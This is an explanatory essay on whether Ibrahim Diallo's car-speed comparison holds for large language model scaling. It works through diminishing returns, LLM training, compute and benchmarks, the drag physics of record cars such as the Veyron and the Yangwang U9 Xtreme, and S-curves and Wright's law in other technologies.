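# Why Raising a Technology's Performance Gets Harder, and Whether the Car-Speed Comparison Holds for AI

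## The car argument about AI, and the terms needed to test it

Many technologies become harder to improve as their performance rises. Early cars needed little extra power to go faster, while the fastest cars today need an enormous amount to gain a few more miles per hour. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, and the term comes up often in a long dispute about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that write text and computer code in products such as ChatGPT. Developers have improved these models largely by training them with more computing power on more text. Some observers think this method can't improve the models much further. Others agree that each improvement takes more resources than the last but still expect rapid progress.

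The programmer Ibrahim Diallo compared AI with cars in a 2026 blog post whose title, *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use*, responds to a popular slogan. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, made "Assume This Is the Worst AI You Will Ever Use" one of four principles in the book *Co-Intelligence*. Mollick meant it as practical advice, according to the summary in *Worst AI Principle*: people who see an AI fail at a task today should plan their work as if the next version will succeed. Kevin Weil, then head of product at OpenAI, said nearly the same thing in an interview that Lenny Distilled excerpts. Diallo thinks the slogan rests on the assumption that the early, fast phase of improvement is still going on.

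### Diallo's argument

In the comparison, horsepower stands for compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. Fuel stands for data, the text a model learns from. The legal speed limit stands for the point past which a better model gives users no further benefit.

Diallo compares the development of language models to that of cars. Cars went from about 10 miles per hour on less than one horsepower to 308 miles per hour on 3,000 horsepower, and the last increases took highly specialized engineering for very little practical gain. Both technologies began modestly. The first Benz was slower than a good horse, and OpenAI's GPT-1, released in 2018, was a modest improvement on existing software. GPT-3 then showed that more data and compute brought large gains. Diallo argues that language models now face the same diminishing returns as cars, and that ten times more compute might add only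 a few percentage points on standard tests.

Diallo argues that both inputs are also running short. Companies have already collected the public text that humans have written, and Diallo compares training on text that models produced to running a car "by siphoning its own exhaust". OpenAI and its partners plan 20 gigawatts of data centers, which Diallo equates with 20 nuclear plants, in a country that takes 15 to 20 years to build one.

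Diallo then turns to the speed limit. Diallo's car can reach 130 miles per hour, but law and safety limit it to between 65 and 90, so another thousand horsepower would not shorten the commute. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is likewise "fast enough" for writing an email, summarizing a document or answering a customer.

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. As performance rises, each further gain costs more.
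2. Language models follow such a curve in compute and data.
3. Compute and data cannot keep growing.
4. Nothing else offsets the rising cost.
5. More performance would be of little use anyway.

Diallo concludes that "the race for sheer size is over" and that developers should turn to making models reliable, truthful and cheap, as carmakers turned to brakes, airbags and fuel economy.

Premise 4 is largely unstated in the post, but the argument depends on it. If better training methods got more performance out of the same compute, models could keep improving after the supply of compute stopped growing. Premises 1 to 4 together support the claim that models will soon improve only slowly. Without premise 3, the gains would be expensive but would continue for as long as someone paid for them.

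If premise 5 is true, a bigger model is a poor purchase even where compute is plentiful, whether or not the other four premises hold. A milder version, that extra performance has some value but less than it costs, may be easier to defend. The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, makes a similar argument using airliners instead of cars. Airliners got steadily faster until the Boeing 747 of the 1960s, and many people expected supersonic travel to follow. Sixty years later most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the expense and the noise. Raffel grants that language models may well keep improving, but doubts whether the improvement will justify training costs, which the research group Epoch AI estimates are rising about fivefold a year.

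The five premises do not imply a wall in the literal sense, a level that models cannot pass. Diallo uses the word and cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has called LLMs a dead end. Diallo takes this to mean that more compute will not improve the models significantly. LeCun's words in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* are narrower: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Even if that is true, scaling could still improve models a great deal.

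### Diminishing returns, ceilings and the pace of progress

A marginal return is the extra performance that one more unit of input brings. Returns diminish when marginal returns shrink as the input grows. Performance still rises, but by less for each added unit. A ceiling is a level that performance cannot pass no matter how much input is added.

Three simple formulas for an input *x* show how much these ideas can differ. The first is the cube root of *x*, which is roughly how a car's top speed depends on its engine power. The second is a logarithm, 1 + log₁₀ *x*. The third is a saturating curve, 10*x*/(*x* + 9), which approaches 10 but never reaches it. All three equal 1 when *x* = 1.

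| Input | Cube root | Logarithm | Saturating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 4.64 | 3.00 | 9.17 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 9.91 |
| Ceiling | none | none | 10 |

Returns diminish in every column. On the logarithm, adding the first 9 units of input raises performance by one point, but the next point takes 90 more units and the one after that takes 900. On the cube root, the first 9 added units bring about 0.13 points each and the last 900 about 0.006 each. Only the saturating curve has a ceiling, but it gives the highest performance of the three at inputs of 10 and 100, and the logarithm does not overtake it until the input reaches about a billion. So the absence of a ceiling is little help to a developer if the curve is shallow enough, and a ceiling may not matter much if it is high.

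The cube root is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as another raised to a fixed exponent (here one third). Researchers have found that the prediction errors of language models also fall as a power law in compute, with a small exponent. They usually plot such a relation on a chart where each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor, which makes the power law a straight line. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that such charts are deceptive because they seem to show steady progress without diminishing returns, although each equal step to the right may take ten times as much compute as the one before.

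Under logarithmic returns, each multiplication of the input by the same factor adds the same amount of performance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. This is close to premises 1 and 2, but Altman disagrees with Diallo on the other three and reaches the opposite conclusion. He foresees no end to the growth of investment in the near future, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and argues that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

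Even if each gain takes more resources than the last, it does not follow from that alone that progress will slow. The economist Scott Sumner came near to drawing that conclusion in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*, in November 2024. Sumner imagined a person who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books and then reads a hundred more. The extra reading would probably not even double the person's knowledge, and Sumner suspected that language models gain as little from additional data. Progress towards superhuman AI might therefore be slower than its proponents expect. The essayist Gwern replied in the comments that returns to AI training "have always diminished, right from the start", and that developers had measured the decline and used it to plan their models. The important questions were how fast returns diminish and what else changes at the same time. Gwern adds in *Scaling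 ‘Diminishing Returns’* that people who use the phrase in this debate really mean returns worse than the known power laws predict.

The pace of improvement depends on how fast the input grows, as well as on how much input each gain requires. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train models doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. If the input to each curve in the table grows at that rate, the logarithm rises by 0.6 points every year. The cube root rises by 59 percent every year, so its absolute gains get larger each year even though each added unit of input brings less than the one before. The saturating curve still levels off near 10.

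If the input instead grew by a fixed amount each year, progress on all three curves would slow, so Diallo's argument depends heavily on premise 3. Ten years of fourfold growth multiply the input about a million times but add six points on the logarithmic curve. The same essay observes that exponential growth in inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain and quickly becomes impossible, although in late 2025 it reported no sign that investment was slowing.

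### How developers train and measure a language model

**Training.** A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each next token in real text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that a model has to learn some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is" and facts about authors or flowers to complete other sentences. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. In a later stage they use reinforcement learning, in which the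 model produces attempts and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of the answer.

**Compute.** Developers measure compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, according to the Chinese news story *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家. Pretraining alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. A model also uses compute every time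 it answers, and it can use more by first working through the problem in written steps. The same survey attributes a growing share of the improvement since January 2025 to this longer reasoning and to the later stages of training. "Horsepower" in Diallo's comparison therefore covers several uses of compute, which may not all have the same returns.

**Training data.** Most pretraining text comes from the web, and developers add books, encyclopedias, academic papers and code. They measure it in tokens. Jurafsky and Martin describe one well-known collection, C4, with 156 billion tokens of English, and a larger open one, Dolma, with three trillion. Raw web pages contain a lot of duplication and boilerplate, so developers filter them heavily, and the amount of usable text depends partly on how strict the filters are. Doubling the data without changing the model roughly doubles the compute needed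 for pretraining.

**Loss.** Loss is the standard measure of how well a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 10 percent, the loss is 2.30; at 50 percent it is 0.69, and at 100 percent, zero. Researchers average this over a long text kept out of the training data. Lower loss is better, so a limit on performance appears as a minimum loss. That minimum must be above zero, because nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave values for two models in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's main test text, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, that is the same as raising the typical probability of the correct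 token from 37 to 40 percent.

**Benchmarks.** Few users care about loss itself, so researchers also test what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Good scores do not guarantee good work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results on tests and usefulness in practice. Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. Timothy B. Lee, in the newsletter Understanding AI, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects on which random guessing earns 25 percent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent, GPT-3 43.9 and GPT-4 86.4. Two years after GPT-4, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2. That small gain does not show that the technology is near its limit, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, and even a model that answered every question correctly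 could not be expected to score much above 93 percent.

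## Why the last miles per hour cost a car so much power

Premise 1 of Diallo's argument, that each gain is harder to achieve than the last, is easier to check for cars than for most technologies. A short formula gives the power a car needs at any speed, and a few record-breaking cars provide data for testing the formula.

### The power needed to hold a speed

A car that holds a steady speed on a level road works against two forces. One comes from the tires, which flex as they roll and turn some of the engine's work into heat. This rolling resistance depends mainly on the car's weight and, in the simple formula, doesn't change with speed. The other force is air drag, which grows quickly with speed. Power is force multiplied by speed, so the power needed at the wheels is

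P = ½ρ·Cd·A·v³ + Crr·m·g·v

Here P is the power in watts, v is the speed in meters per second, and ρ (rho) is the density of air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic meter. A is the frontal area, the size of the car's outline seen from straight ahead. Cd is the drag coefficient, which is lower for more streamlined shapes. Engineers often multiply Cd and A into a single figure, the drag area. In the second term, m is the car's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.8 m/s²), and Crr is the coefficient of rolling resistance. Colorado State University's *Vehicle Power Requirements* gives typical values of 0.3 for Cd and 0.015 for Crr.

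Drag grows with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. A car going twice as fast runs into twice as much air each second and pushes that air aside twice as fast, so the force is four times as great. The car also travels twice as far against that force each second, so overcoming drag takes eight times the power, while the power lost in the tires only doubles.

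The Bugatti Veyron, a two-seat sports car that went into production in 2005, is a good example. Car and Driver's *Bugatti Veyron 16.4* (2008) gives it a frontal area of 22.3 square feet (2.07 m²) and a weight of 4,486 pounds (2,035 kg). Before a top-speed run, the driver turns a special key, which lowers the car and retracts most of the rear wing. MOTOR's *Bugatti Veyron secrets revealed* (2005) puts the drag coefficient in this setting at 0.36. Multiplying that by the frontal area gives a drag area of about 0.75 m². The engine produces 736 kilowatts (kW), or about 1,000 horsepower. Bugatti's *407 km/h* gives the official top speed as 407 km/h (253 mph, or 113 meters per second).

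At that speed the formula gives a drag force of about 5,700 newtons, roughly the weight of 580 kg, and a rolling resistance of 300 newtons. Multiplying each force by the speed gives 647 kW to overcome drag and 34 kW to overcome rolling resistance. The total of 681 kW is about 92 percent of the engine's rated output. The remaining 8 percent is a plausible figure for losses between the engine and the wheels. Other published weights for the Veyron are up to about 150 kg lower, but using them changes the total by less than 1 percent.

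At half the speed, the same car needs 98 kW, about a seventh as much. The ratio is a little below eight because rolling resistance makes up a larger share at lower speeds. MOTOR reports that the Veyron needs no more than 200 kW to reach 250 km/h. The formula gives 171 kW at the wheels, which agrees well enough.

| Speed (km/h) | Against drag (kW) | Against rolling resistance (kW) | Total (kW, rounded) | For 1 km/h more (kW) |
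|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 77 | 17 | 93 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 259 | 25 | 284 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 614 | 33 | 647 | 4.7 |

Going one kilometer per hour faster takes nearly 13 times as much extra power at 400 km/h as at 100. The last 25 km/h, from 382 to 407, take another 114 kW, more than the car needs in total to cruise at 200.

Wherever drag dominates, however, 10 percent more speed takes about 33 percent more power, whether the car starts from 200 km/h or 400. Every power law has this property. The last miles per hour take so much extra power because the 33 percent is added to an amount that is already very large.

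### Why acceleration fades

A fast car also gains speed more and more slowly during a single run. Drag is only part of the reason, and it hardly matters in the first few seconds.

When a car starts from a standstill, its tires limit how fast it can accelerate. They can push on the road with a force roughly equal to the car's weight before they slip, so a car with four driven wheels can accelerate at no more than about 1 g (9.8 m/s²), however strong its engine. Car and Driver measured slightly more than 1 g in the Veyron up to 50 mph, and another hundred horsepower would not have made it accelerate faster at those speeds. According to MOTOR, the car could spin its wheels even in third gear with the stability control switched off.

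Engine power becomes the limit at a little over 120 km/h, if the engine delivers its full output. Since power is force times speed, an engine of fixed power pushes less hard the faster the car goes. Acceleration is a = P/(m·v), so it halves when speed doubles, even without air resistance. Kinetic energy gives the same result because it grows with the square of speed. Going from 290 to 300 km/h adds about three times as much kinetic energy as going from 90 to 100.

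Drag also takes a growing share of the driving force as the car speeds up. The car's acceleration is the driving force, P/v, minus drag and rolling resistance, all divided by its mass. It falls to zero at top speed. The next table applies this to the Veyron in its low-drag setting, assuming a constant 681 kW at the wheels and a grip limit of 1 g.

| Gain in speed (km/h) | Time without drag or rolling resistance (s) | Time with both (s) |
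|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 290 to 300 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 390 to 400 | 0.9 | 12 |

So gaining 10 km/h takes about 40 times as long near top speed as at 100 km/h, mostly because of air resistance. In Car and Driver's test, the Veyron went from 60 to 70 mph in 0.5 seconds and from 190 to 200 mph in 4.5 seconds. The first figure closely matches the calculation. Around 300 km/h, however, the measured car was slower than the calculated one, at about 2 seconds per 10 km/h. The calculation leaves out gear changes and the extra drag of the car's normal setting. It is closer over the final stretch, where the steps from 300 to 400 km/h add up to about 36 seconds. MOTOR's figures of 16.7 seconds to 300 km/h and 55 seconds to top speed leave about 38 seconds for the rest. Wolfgang Schreiber, the engineer in charge of the car, told the magazine that patience "is really only required for the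 final 25km/h."

A more powerful car reaches a higher speed before drag takes over, but the pattern stays the same. In June 2026 the Koenigsegg Jesko Absolut reached 305 km/h in 8.54 seconds, an average gain of 36 km/h per second, according to Zero2Turbo's *Koenigsegg Jesko Absolut Becomes First Production Car To Exceed 300 km/h* (2026). Over the next 4.2 seconds it gained another 68 km/h, or 16 km/h per second.

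### The first decades of the car

The easy early gains in Diallo's comparison came over decades, from one car model to the next. The physics of a single run explains only some of them.

*This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* gives the first Benz's power as 0.75 horsepower and its speed as about 10 mph. Air resistance hardly matters at that speed. Even the large Veyron would need only about 40 watts to overcome air resistance at 10 mph, compared with more than 1,300 watts to overcome the rolling resistance of its tires. Its air resistance doesn't exceed its rolling resistance until about 93 km/h (58 mph). Below that speed, the power a car needs doesn't grow much faster than its speed. The 1901 Mercedes had 35 horsepower and a top speed of 47 mph, so each additional mile per hour since the first Benz had taken, on average, a little less than one horsepower.

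The extra power needed for each additional mile per hour then rose, but not steadily. Diallo's next example, the Duesenberg Model J of the late 1920s, reached 119 mph on 265 horsepower, which is about 3.2 additional horsepower for each mile per hour gained since the Mercedes. The McLaren F1 of the 1990s reached 240 mph on 618 horsepower, or about 2.9 additional horsepower per mile per hour gained, slightly less than in the previous step although the speeds were far higher.

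If the McLaren had kept the Duesenberg's drag area, its engine would have taken it to only about 158 mph. The gap between that and its actual top speed suggests that drag area fell by around 70 percent between the two cars, though this figure is rough because the cars' gearing and the makers' methods of rating engines differed. For some 65 years, better body shapes roughly offset the extra power needed to go faster. Premise 4 rules out this kind of offset for language models.

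### Testing the cube law on record cars

If drag area stays the same and rolling resistance is small, top speed should vary with the cube root of power. Bugatti came close to a controlled test of this when it turned the Veyron into the Veyron Super Sport. Evo's *Bugatti Veyron (2005 - 2015)* reports that the new version had larger turbochargers, freer-flowing manifolds and bigger coolers for the intake air, and weighed about 100 kg more. Power rose from 736 to 883 kW, according to Bugatti (2019). By the cube law, the Super Sport should have reached 432 km/h, and in 2010 it reached 431.

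| Starting car and its top speed | Later car | Power multiplied by | Predicted (km/h) | Actual (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veyron, 407 km/h | Veyron Super Sport (2010) | 1.20 | 432 | 431 |
| Veyron Super Sport, 431 km/h | Chiron Super Sport 300+ (2019) | 1.33 | 474 | 490 |
| McLaren F1, 386 km/h | Veyron (2005) | 1.60 | 451 | 407 |
| McLaren F1, 386 km/h | Yangwang U9 Xtreme (2026) | 4.82 | 652 | 503 |

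A match to within 2 km/h is partly luck, because top speeds vary with the weather, the track and the driver. In Bugatti's account of the Veyron's record attempt, the car reached only 380 km/h at first, then 411 km/h a few days later in good conditions.

The Chiron Super Sport 300+ did better than the law predicts, probably because its designers also reduced drag. Bugatti says the longer tail keeps air attached to the body for longer, which shrinks the disturbed area behind the car. Cutting drag area by about 10 percent would account for the whole difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Chiron made its record run in only one direction. A tailwind of 10 km/h adds almost 7 km/h to the top speed of a car at its drag limit, so the stricter records average two runs in opposite directions.

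The Veyron, however, was 44 km/h slower than the McLaren's figures would predict. The cube law holds for a given shape, and the two cars had different shapes. McLaren reports a drag coefficient of 0.32 for its car, compared with 0.36 for the Veyron. Working backwards from the McLaren's top speed, with the same allowance for losses, gives a drag area of about 0.55 m², a quarter less than the Veyron's.

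### Where the Yangwang's extra power went

The prediction is off by far more for the U9 Xtreme, an electric car from BYD's luxury brand Yangwang. Evo's *Yangwang's U9X breaks the 500km/h barrier, but SSC's record still stands* reports that the car reached 503.17 km/h (312.65 mph) on a closed highway in Abu Dhabi on November 1, 2026. This beat its 2025 mark of 496 km/h, the figure in Diallo's post. The new record is for a one-way run, and the American SSC Tuatara still holds the two-way record, at 455 km/h.

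The U9 Xtreme has 2,220 kW, according to electrive's *BYD's Yangwang U9 Xtreme is the fastest production car in the world* (2025). The McLaren had 461 kW, and by the cube law it would have needed about 1,020 kW to reach 503 km/h. The U9 Xtreme has 89 percent more power than the Chiron but went 2.6 percent faster, a gain that should require only 8 percent more power under the same law.

Size and weight explain a modest part of this. The formula gives about 1,380 kW at 503 km/h if we use the Veyron's drag area instead of the McLaren's and the 2,480 kg that WhichCar lists for the U9 Xtreme. The extra 1,340 kg over the McLaren adds only about 30 kW in rolling resistance, although a heavier car also needs more road to build up speed.

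That leaves over 800 kW. If drag had used all of it, the car's drag area would have to be about 1.2 m², which seems too large for a low sports car about as wide as the Veyron. More likely, the U9 Xtreme has never reached the speed at which overcoming drag takes its full power. On the 2025 run in Germany, it went from 400 to 470 km/h in just under 10 seconds, according to Man of Many. Accelerating a car that heavy that quickly takes an average of about 580 kW on top of the power needed to overcome drag, and a car close to its drag limit would not have had that much power left.

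According to Carscoops' *Yangwang's Driver Pulled Early At 308 MPH* (2026), however, the run ended because the car began to drift out of its lane at about 490 km/h and the driver, Marc Basseng, lifted off the throttle. By the same account, another second and a half at full power could have taken the car past 500 km/h.

The preparations in Abu Dhabi also suggest that something other than drag limited the car's speed. On the first day the car reached only 490 km/h. The engineers then set the rear wing at a steeper angle for more downforce, the air pressure that holds a car on the road, and changed the suspension settings and tire pressures, according to Motoroids' *BYD Yangwang U9 Xtreme Crosses 500kmph, Sets New Production Car Speed Record*. The next day it went 13 km/h faster. A steeper wing normally adds drag, so the change should have made the car slower if drag had been the limit.

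Stability is therefore one of several practical limits on top speed besides drag. Downforce steadies a car but adds drag. The Veyron has 350 kg of downforce in its handling mode but, according to MOTOR, only 40 kg in its top-speed mode, all of it at the rear. One driver wrecked a Veyron prototype at more than 400 km/h, according to Evo. iDNES.cz's *Čínský hypersport na běžné silnici překonal rychlost 500 km/h* reports that a U9 Xtreme hit a barrier during high-speed testing and broke apart at both ends, though its driver was unhurt.

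Heat is another limit. Schreiber told MOTOR that for every 1,000 horsepower the Veyron's engine sends to the wheels, another 1,000 goes into the cooling system and 1,000 out through the exhaust. The car needs ten radiators, and the air that flows through the car to cool them raises its drag coefficient, so part of any added power goes into overcoming the drag that cooling adds.

An electric car wastes less energy as heat, but storing enough energy is difficult. At full power, the U9 Xtreme's 80-kilowatt-hour battery would last little more than two minutes, and its output drops to about 1,800 kW at 20 percent charge. The car runs at an unusually high 1,200 volts, so it needs less current for the same power. According to the company's figures in ecomento's *BYD* (2026), this produces up to 67 percent less heat than an 800-volt system.

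The tires may be the hardest part. The force pulling a tire apart as it spins grows with the square of speed. On the Veyron's rear tires, which are 71 centimeters across, every gram of tread at 407 km/h pulls outwards as if it weighed about 3.7 kg. No existing tire could withstand this force, and a supplier spent five years developing one that could, according to Bugatti's *The realization of an intractable dream* (2025). The later Chiron Super Sport has tires with reinforced belts, and engineers checked the tires on a test bench built for the Space Shuttle, according to carsales. The manufacturer X-rays each tire for flaws.

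The U9 Xtreme's motors pull so hard that the rims can turn inside the tires. Engineers roughened the surface where the two meet to reduce slipping. In Abu Dhabi, crews had to clear sand from the road because it could have destroyed the tires above 400 km/h.

Gearing matters in cars with combustion engines, which give full power only near one engine speed. The top gear has to bring the engine close to that speed when the car reaches its top speed, where drag and power balance. At 253 mph, the Veyron's engine turns at 6,250 revolutions per minute, near its power peak at 6,000. A faster car needs longer gears. The record-speed Chiron changes from sixth to seventh at 403 km/h (250 mph), almost the Veyron's top speed, according to TopAuto's *How Bugatti modified the Chiron to reach 490km/h*. The gearbox must also withstand the load. Evo reports that the engineers could have drawn more power from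 the Super Sport's engine, but the gearbox wasn't strong enough.

This helps explain why Stella Li, a BYD executive, told Gallagher in *This Chinese electric hypercar just became the fastest production car* that "every additional 1km/h is a huge effort." Much of that effort goes into parts that don't appear in the formula. The last two rows of the record table therefore can't give a reliable exponent for how power rises with speed, especially since the cars differ in shape, weight and purpose, and at least one probably had power left over.

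### Lower drag and the question of a ceiling

Designers who can't add power can try to cut drag, but top speed rises only with the cube root of the factor by which drag area falls. Reducing drag area by 20 percent has the same effect as adding 25 percent to power, and raises top speed by about 8 percent. It would take the Veyron from 407 to about 438 km/h. Halving the drag area would raise top speed by 26 percent. The Veyron's special key lowers its drag coefficient to 0.36 from a normal value that MOTOR gives as 0.37 and Car and Driver as 0.39. By the formula alone, that reduction would add between 4 and 11 km/h.

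However, improvements in power and drag multiply each other. Doubling the power and halving the drag area raises top speed by 59 percent, as much as quadrupling the power would. The McLaren had both more power and a smaller drag area when it doubled the Duesenberg's speed. Improving the shape gains less once a car is already smooth, and the car still has to hold people, wheels and radiators.

The drag formula sets no maximum speed. With the U9 Xtreme's 2,220 kW, a car shaped like the Veyron could in principle reach about 590 km/h. It would need about 11,000 kW to reach 1,000 km/h if its drag coefficient stayed the same, which is doubtful so close to the speed of sound.

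Tire grip would limit the car's speed sooner. The tires can push the car forward with a force about equal to its weight, and at roughly 750 km/h the drag on a Veyron would equal that force. Beyond this point, a stronger engine would only spin the wheels. Engineers could raise the limit by adding downforce, which would also add drag, or they could stop driving the car through its wheels, as the builders of jet- and rocket-powered cars have done.

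## How performance curves bend in other technologies

Cars support premise 1 of Diallo's argument, that each gain is harder to achieve than the last. Most technologies have no single formula like the one for air drag. Many still get harder to improve, but for different reasons, and a forecaster needs to know which reason applies. Some technologies have stalled for decades, while computer chips improved at a steady percentage rate for over forty years, though each improvement took more work than the last.

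### Four causes of rising difficulty

A physical law can tie performance to an input, as the cube law does for cars. Engineers can calculate such a curve in advance. They can improve its constants, such as a car's drag area, but not its exponent.

Improvement also gets harder because the easy improvements tend to come first, even when nobody picks them out on purpose. The economist John Muth described this with a model, which *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) later extended. Suppose a factory keeps trying new ways to do one job. Each attempt has a random cost between 0 and 1, and the factory adopts it only if it is cheaper than the current method. Half of all attempts succeed when the current cost is 0.5, but only one in a hundred succeeds when it is 0.01. Each success still halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer.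 The average cost after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + *t*), so it takes 9 attempts to reach 0.1, 99 to reach 0.01 and 999 to reach 0.001, which is close to a power law.

Progress is slower still when the parts of a product constrain one another, as the Veyron's cooling system and body shape did. McNerney and colleagues assume that changing one part also changes the costs of some others, and that engineers keep the change only if the total cost of the affected parts falls. If every part currently costs 0.1, a random change succeeds one time in ten when it affects only one part, but about one time in 220 when it affects three.

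In this model, cost eventually falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(γ*d*), where *d* is the number of parts that each change affects and γ (gamma) measures how hard a single part is to improve. If γ is 1 and the parts are independent, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. If γ is still 1 but each change affects three parts, it takes eight times as many. The exponent does not depend on the total number of parts. In most real products, some parts have more links to other parts than others do, and the part that is slowest to improve eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves. Designers can speed up that improvement by reducing the links around the slowest part.

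Such bottlenecks also make progress uneven. The simulated technology improved steadily when several similar parts shared the cost, but when a single part accounted for most of it, the technology stood still for long periods and then improved in one large jump. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) built a forecasting model, Step And Wait, around this kind of uneven progress. A few flat years are therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit.

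Some measures of performance have a true limit. An electric motor can't deliver more energy than it takes in, so a motor with 95 percent efficiency can gain at most five percentage points, however much its makers spend. Even then, the size of an improvement depends on how it is measured. Halving the motor's losses raises its efficiency by only 2.5 points, but it also halves the waste heat that the cooling system has to remove.

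### S-curves and successor technologies

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularized the S-curve among managers in the 1980s. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort companies put into it. At first, effort improves performance only slowly, because researchers are still learning and many of their experiments fail. Performance then climbs quickly, and finally flattens as the technology approaches a limit. A successor technology has its own S-curve, which often starts below the old one and ends above it. Companies that keep investing in the old technology after its curve flattens risk losing their market to newcomers who started with the successor.

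S-curves are easier to recognize afterwards than to forecast. In the usual formula, the logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling that performance has reached. At 10 percent of the ceiling, that rate is still 90 percent of its original value, so the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth. A forecaster with slightly noisy data from this early phase can't tell a ceiling of 100 from a ceiling of 1,000.

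The land speed record is a case of one technology taking over from another. The first official record, in 1898, went to an electric car that reached 39 mph. By 1947 John Cobb had reached 394 mph in a car with two aircraft piston engines. Over the next 17 years the record rose by only 9 mph, to 403 mph. Donald Campbell set that record in July 1964 in a car with a gas turbine of about 4,000 horsepower driving the wheels. Jet cars then took over, and by November 1965 Craig Breedlove had raised the record to 601 mph.

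A jet engine pushes a car forward by throwing gas backwards. The wheels only have to carry and steer the car, so tire grip no longer limits the driving force, and the car needs no gearbox. But air drag remains, and at the same drag area, 601 mph takes more than three times as much power as 403 mph. The record took 18 years to rise another 33 mph. In 1997 the British car ThrustSSC, with two jet engines, broke the sound barrier at 763 mph, and nobody has beaten that speed since. Its planned successor, Bloodhound, was meant to reach 1,000 mph, which would take more than twice the power at the same drag area. The company behind it went into administration, a form of bankruptcy, in 2018.

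Recordkeeping rules and sponsorship, as well as engineering, contributed to the jump in the mid-1960s. Breedlove had already driven a jet car at 407 mph in 1963, but officials did not recognize the record at first, partly because the engine did not drive the wheels. Two rival tire companies, Goodyear and Firestone, also backed competing teams. Wheel-driven cars kept getting faster long after they lost the overall record, going from 403 mph in 1964 to 463 mph in 2018.

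Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School found that a plateau can also result from what engineers believe. In two papers from 1992, he tested the S-curve on the history of computer disk drives. The first paper showed that the performance of individual components did follow S-curves, but that the curves flattened at far higher levels in some companies than in others. A company that expects a technology to stop improving moves its engineers to something else, which may itself cause the plateau at that company.

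In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that new companies had an advantage over established ones in architectural innovation (putting components together in a new way), but not in developing new components. An engineer who watches the S-curve of a single component could easily miss a successor with a new architecture, because its components may be familiar.

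A series of S-curves can also add up to a long period of steady growth. *The real cost of sequencing* explains two trends in computing this way. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and Kryder's law describes a roughly yearly doubling in the density of data on hard drives. Progress from each innovation behind these trends eventually slowed, but engineers had another one ready.

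### Technologies that kept getting cheaper

The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that airplanes became cheaper to build as a factory made more of them. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), the savings came from workers' growing experience, better use of materials and better tools. Wright looked only at the manufacture of a fixed design and left out improvements from new designs.

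Economists now use the name Wright's law for a more general claim, that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles. Cost is proportional to *y*^−α, where *y* is cumulative output. McNerney and colleagues give 20 percent as a typical fall, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32.

The following table applies that figure to an imaginary aircraft whose hundredth copy costs $1 million. The last two columns compare a factory that doubles its cumulative output every year with one that builds 100 aircraft a year.

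| Aircraft built so far | Cost of the latest one | Saving per extra aircraft built | Year reached if total doubles yearly | Year reached at 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000,000 | | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | $800,000 | $2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 400 | $640,000 | $800 | 3 | 4 |
| 800 | $512,000 | $320 | 4 | 8 |
| 1,600 | $409,600 | $128 | 5 | 16 |

Returns diminish at both factories. Halving the original cost takes about 8.6 times the original output, and cutting it to a tenth takes almost 1,300 times. But the first factory's costs fall by 20 percent every year for as long as its output keeps doubling, while each reduction at the second factory takes longer than the one before.

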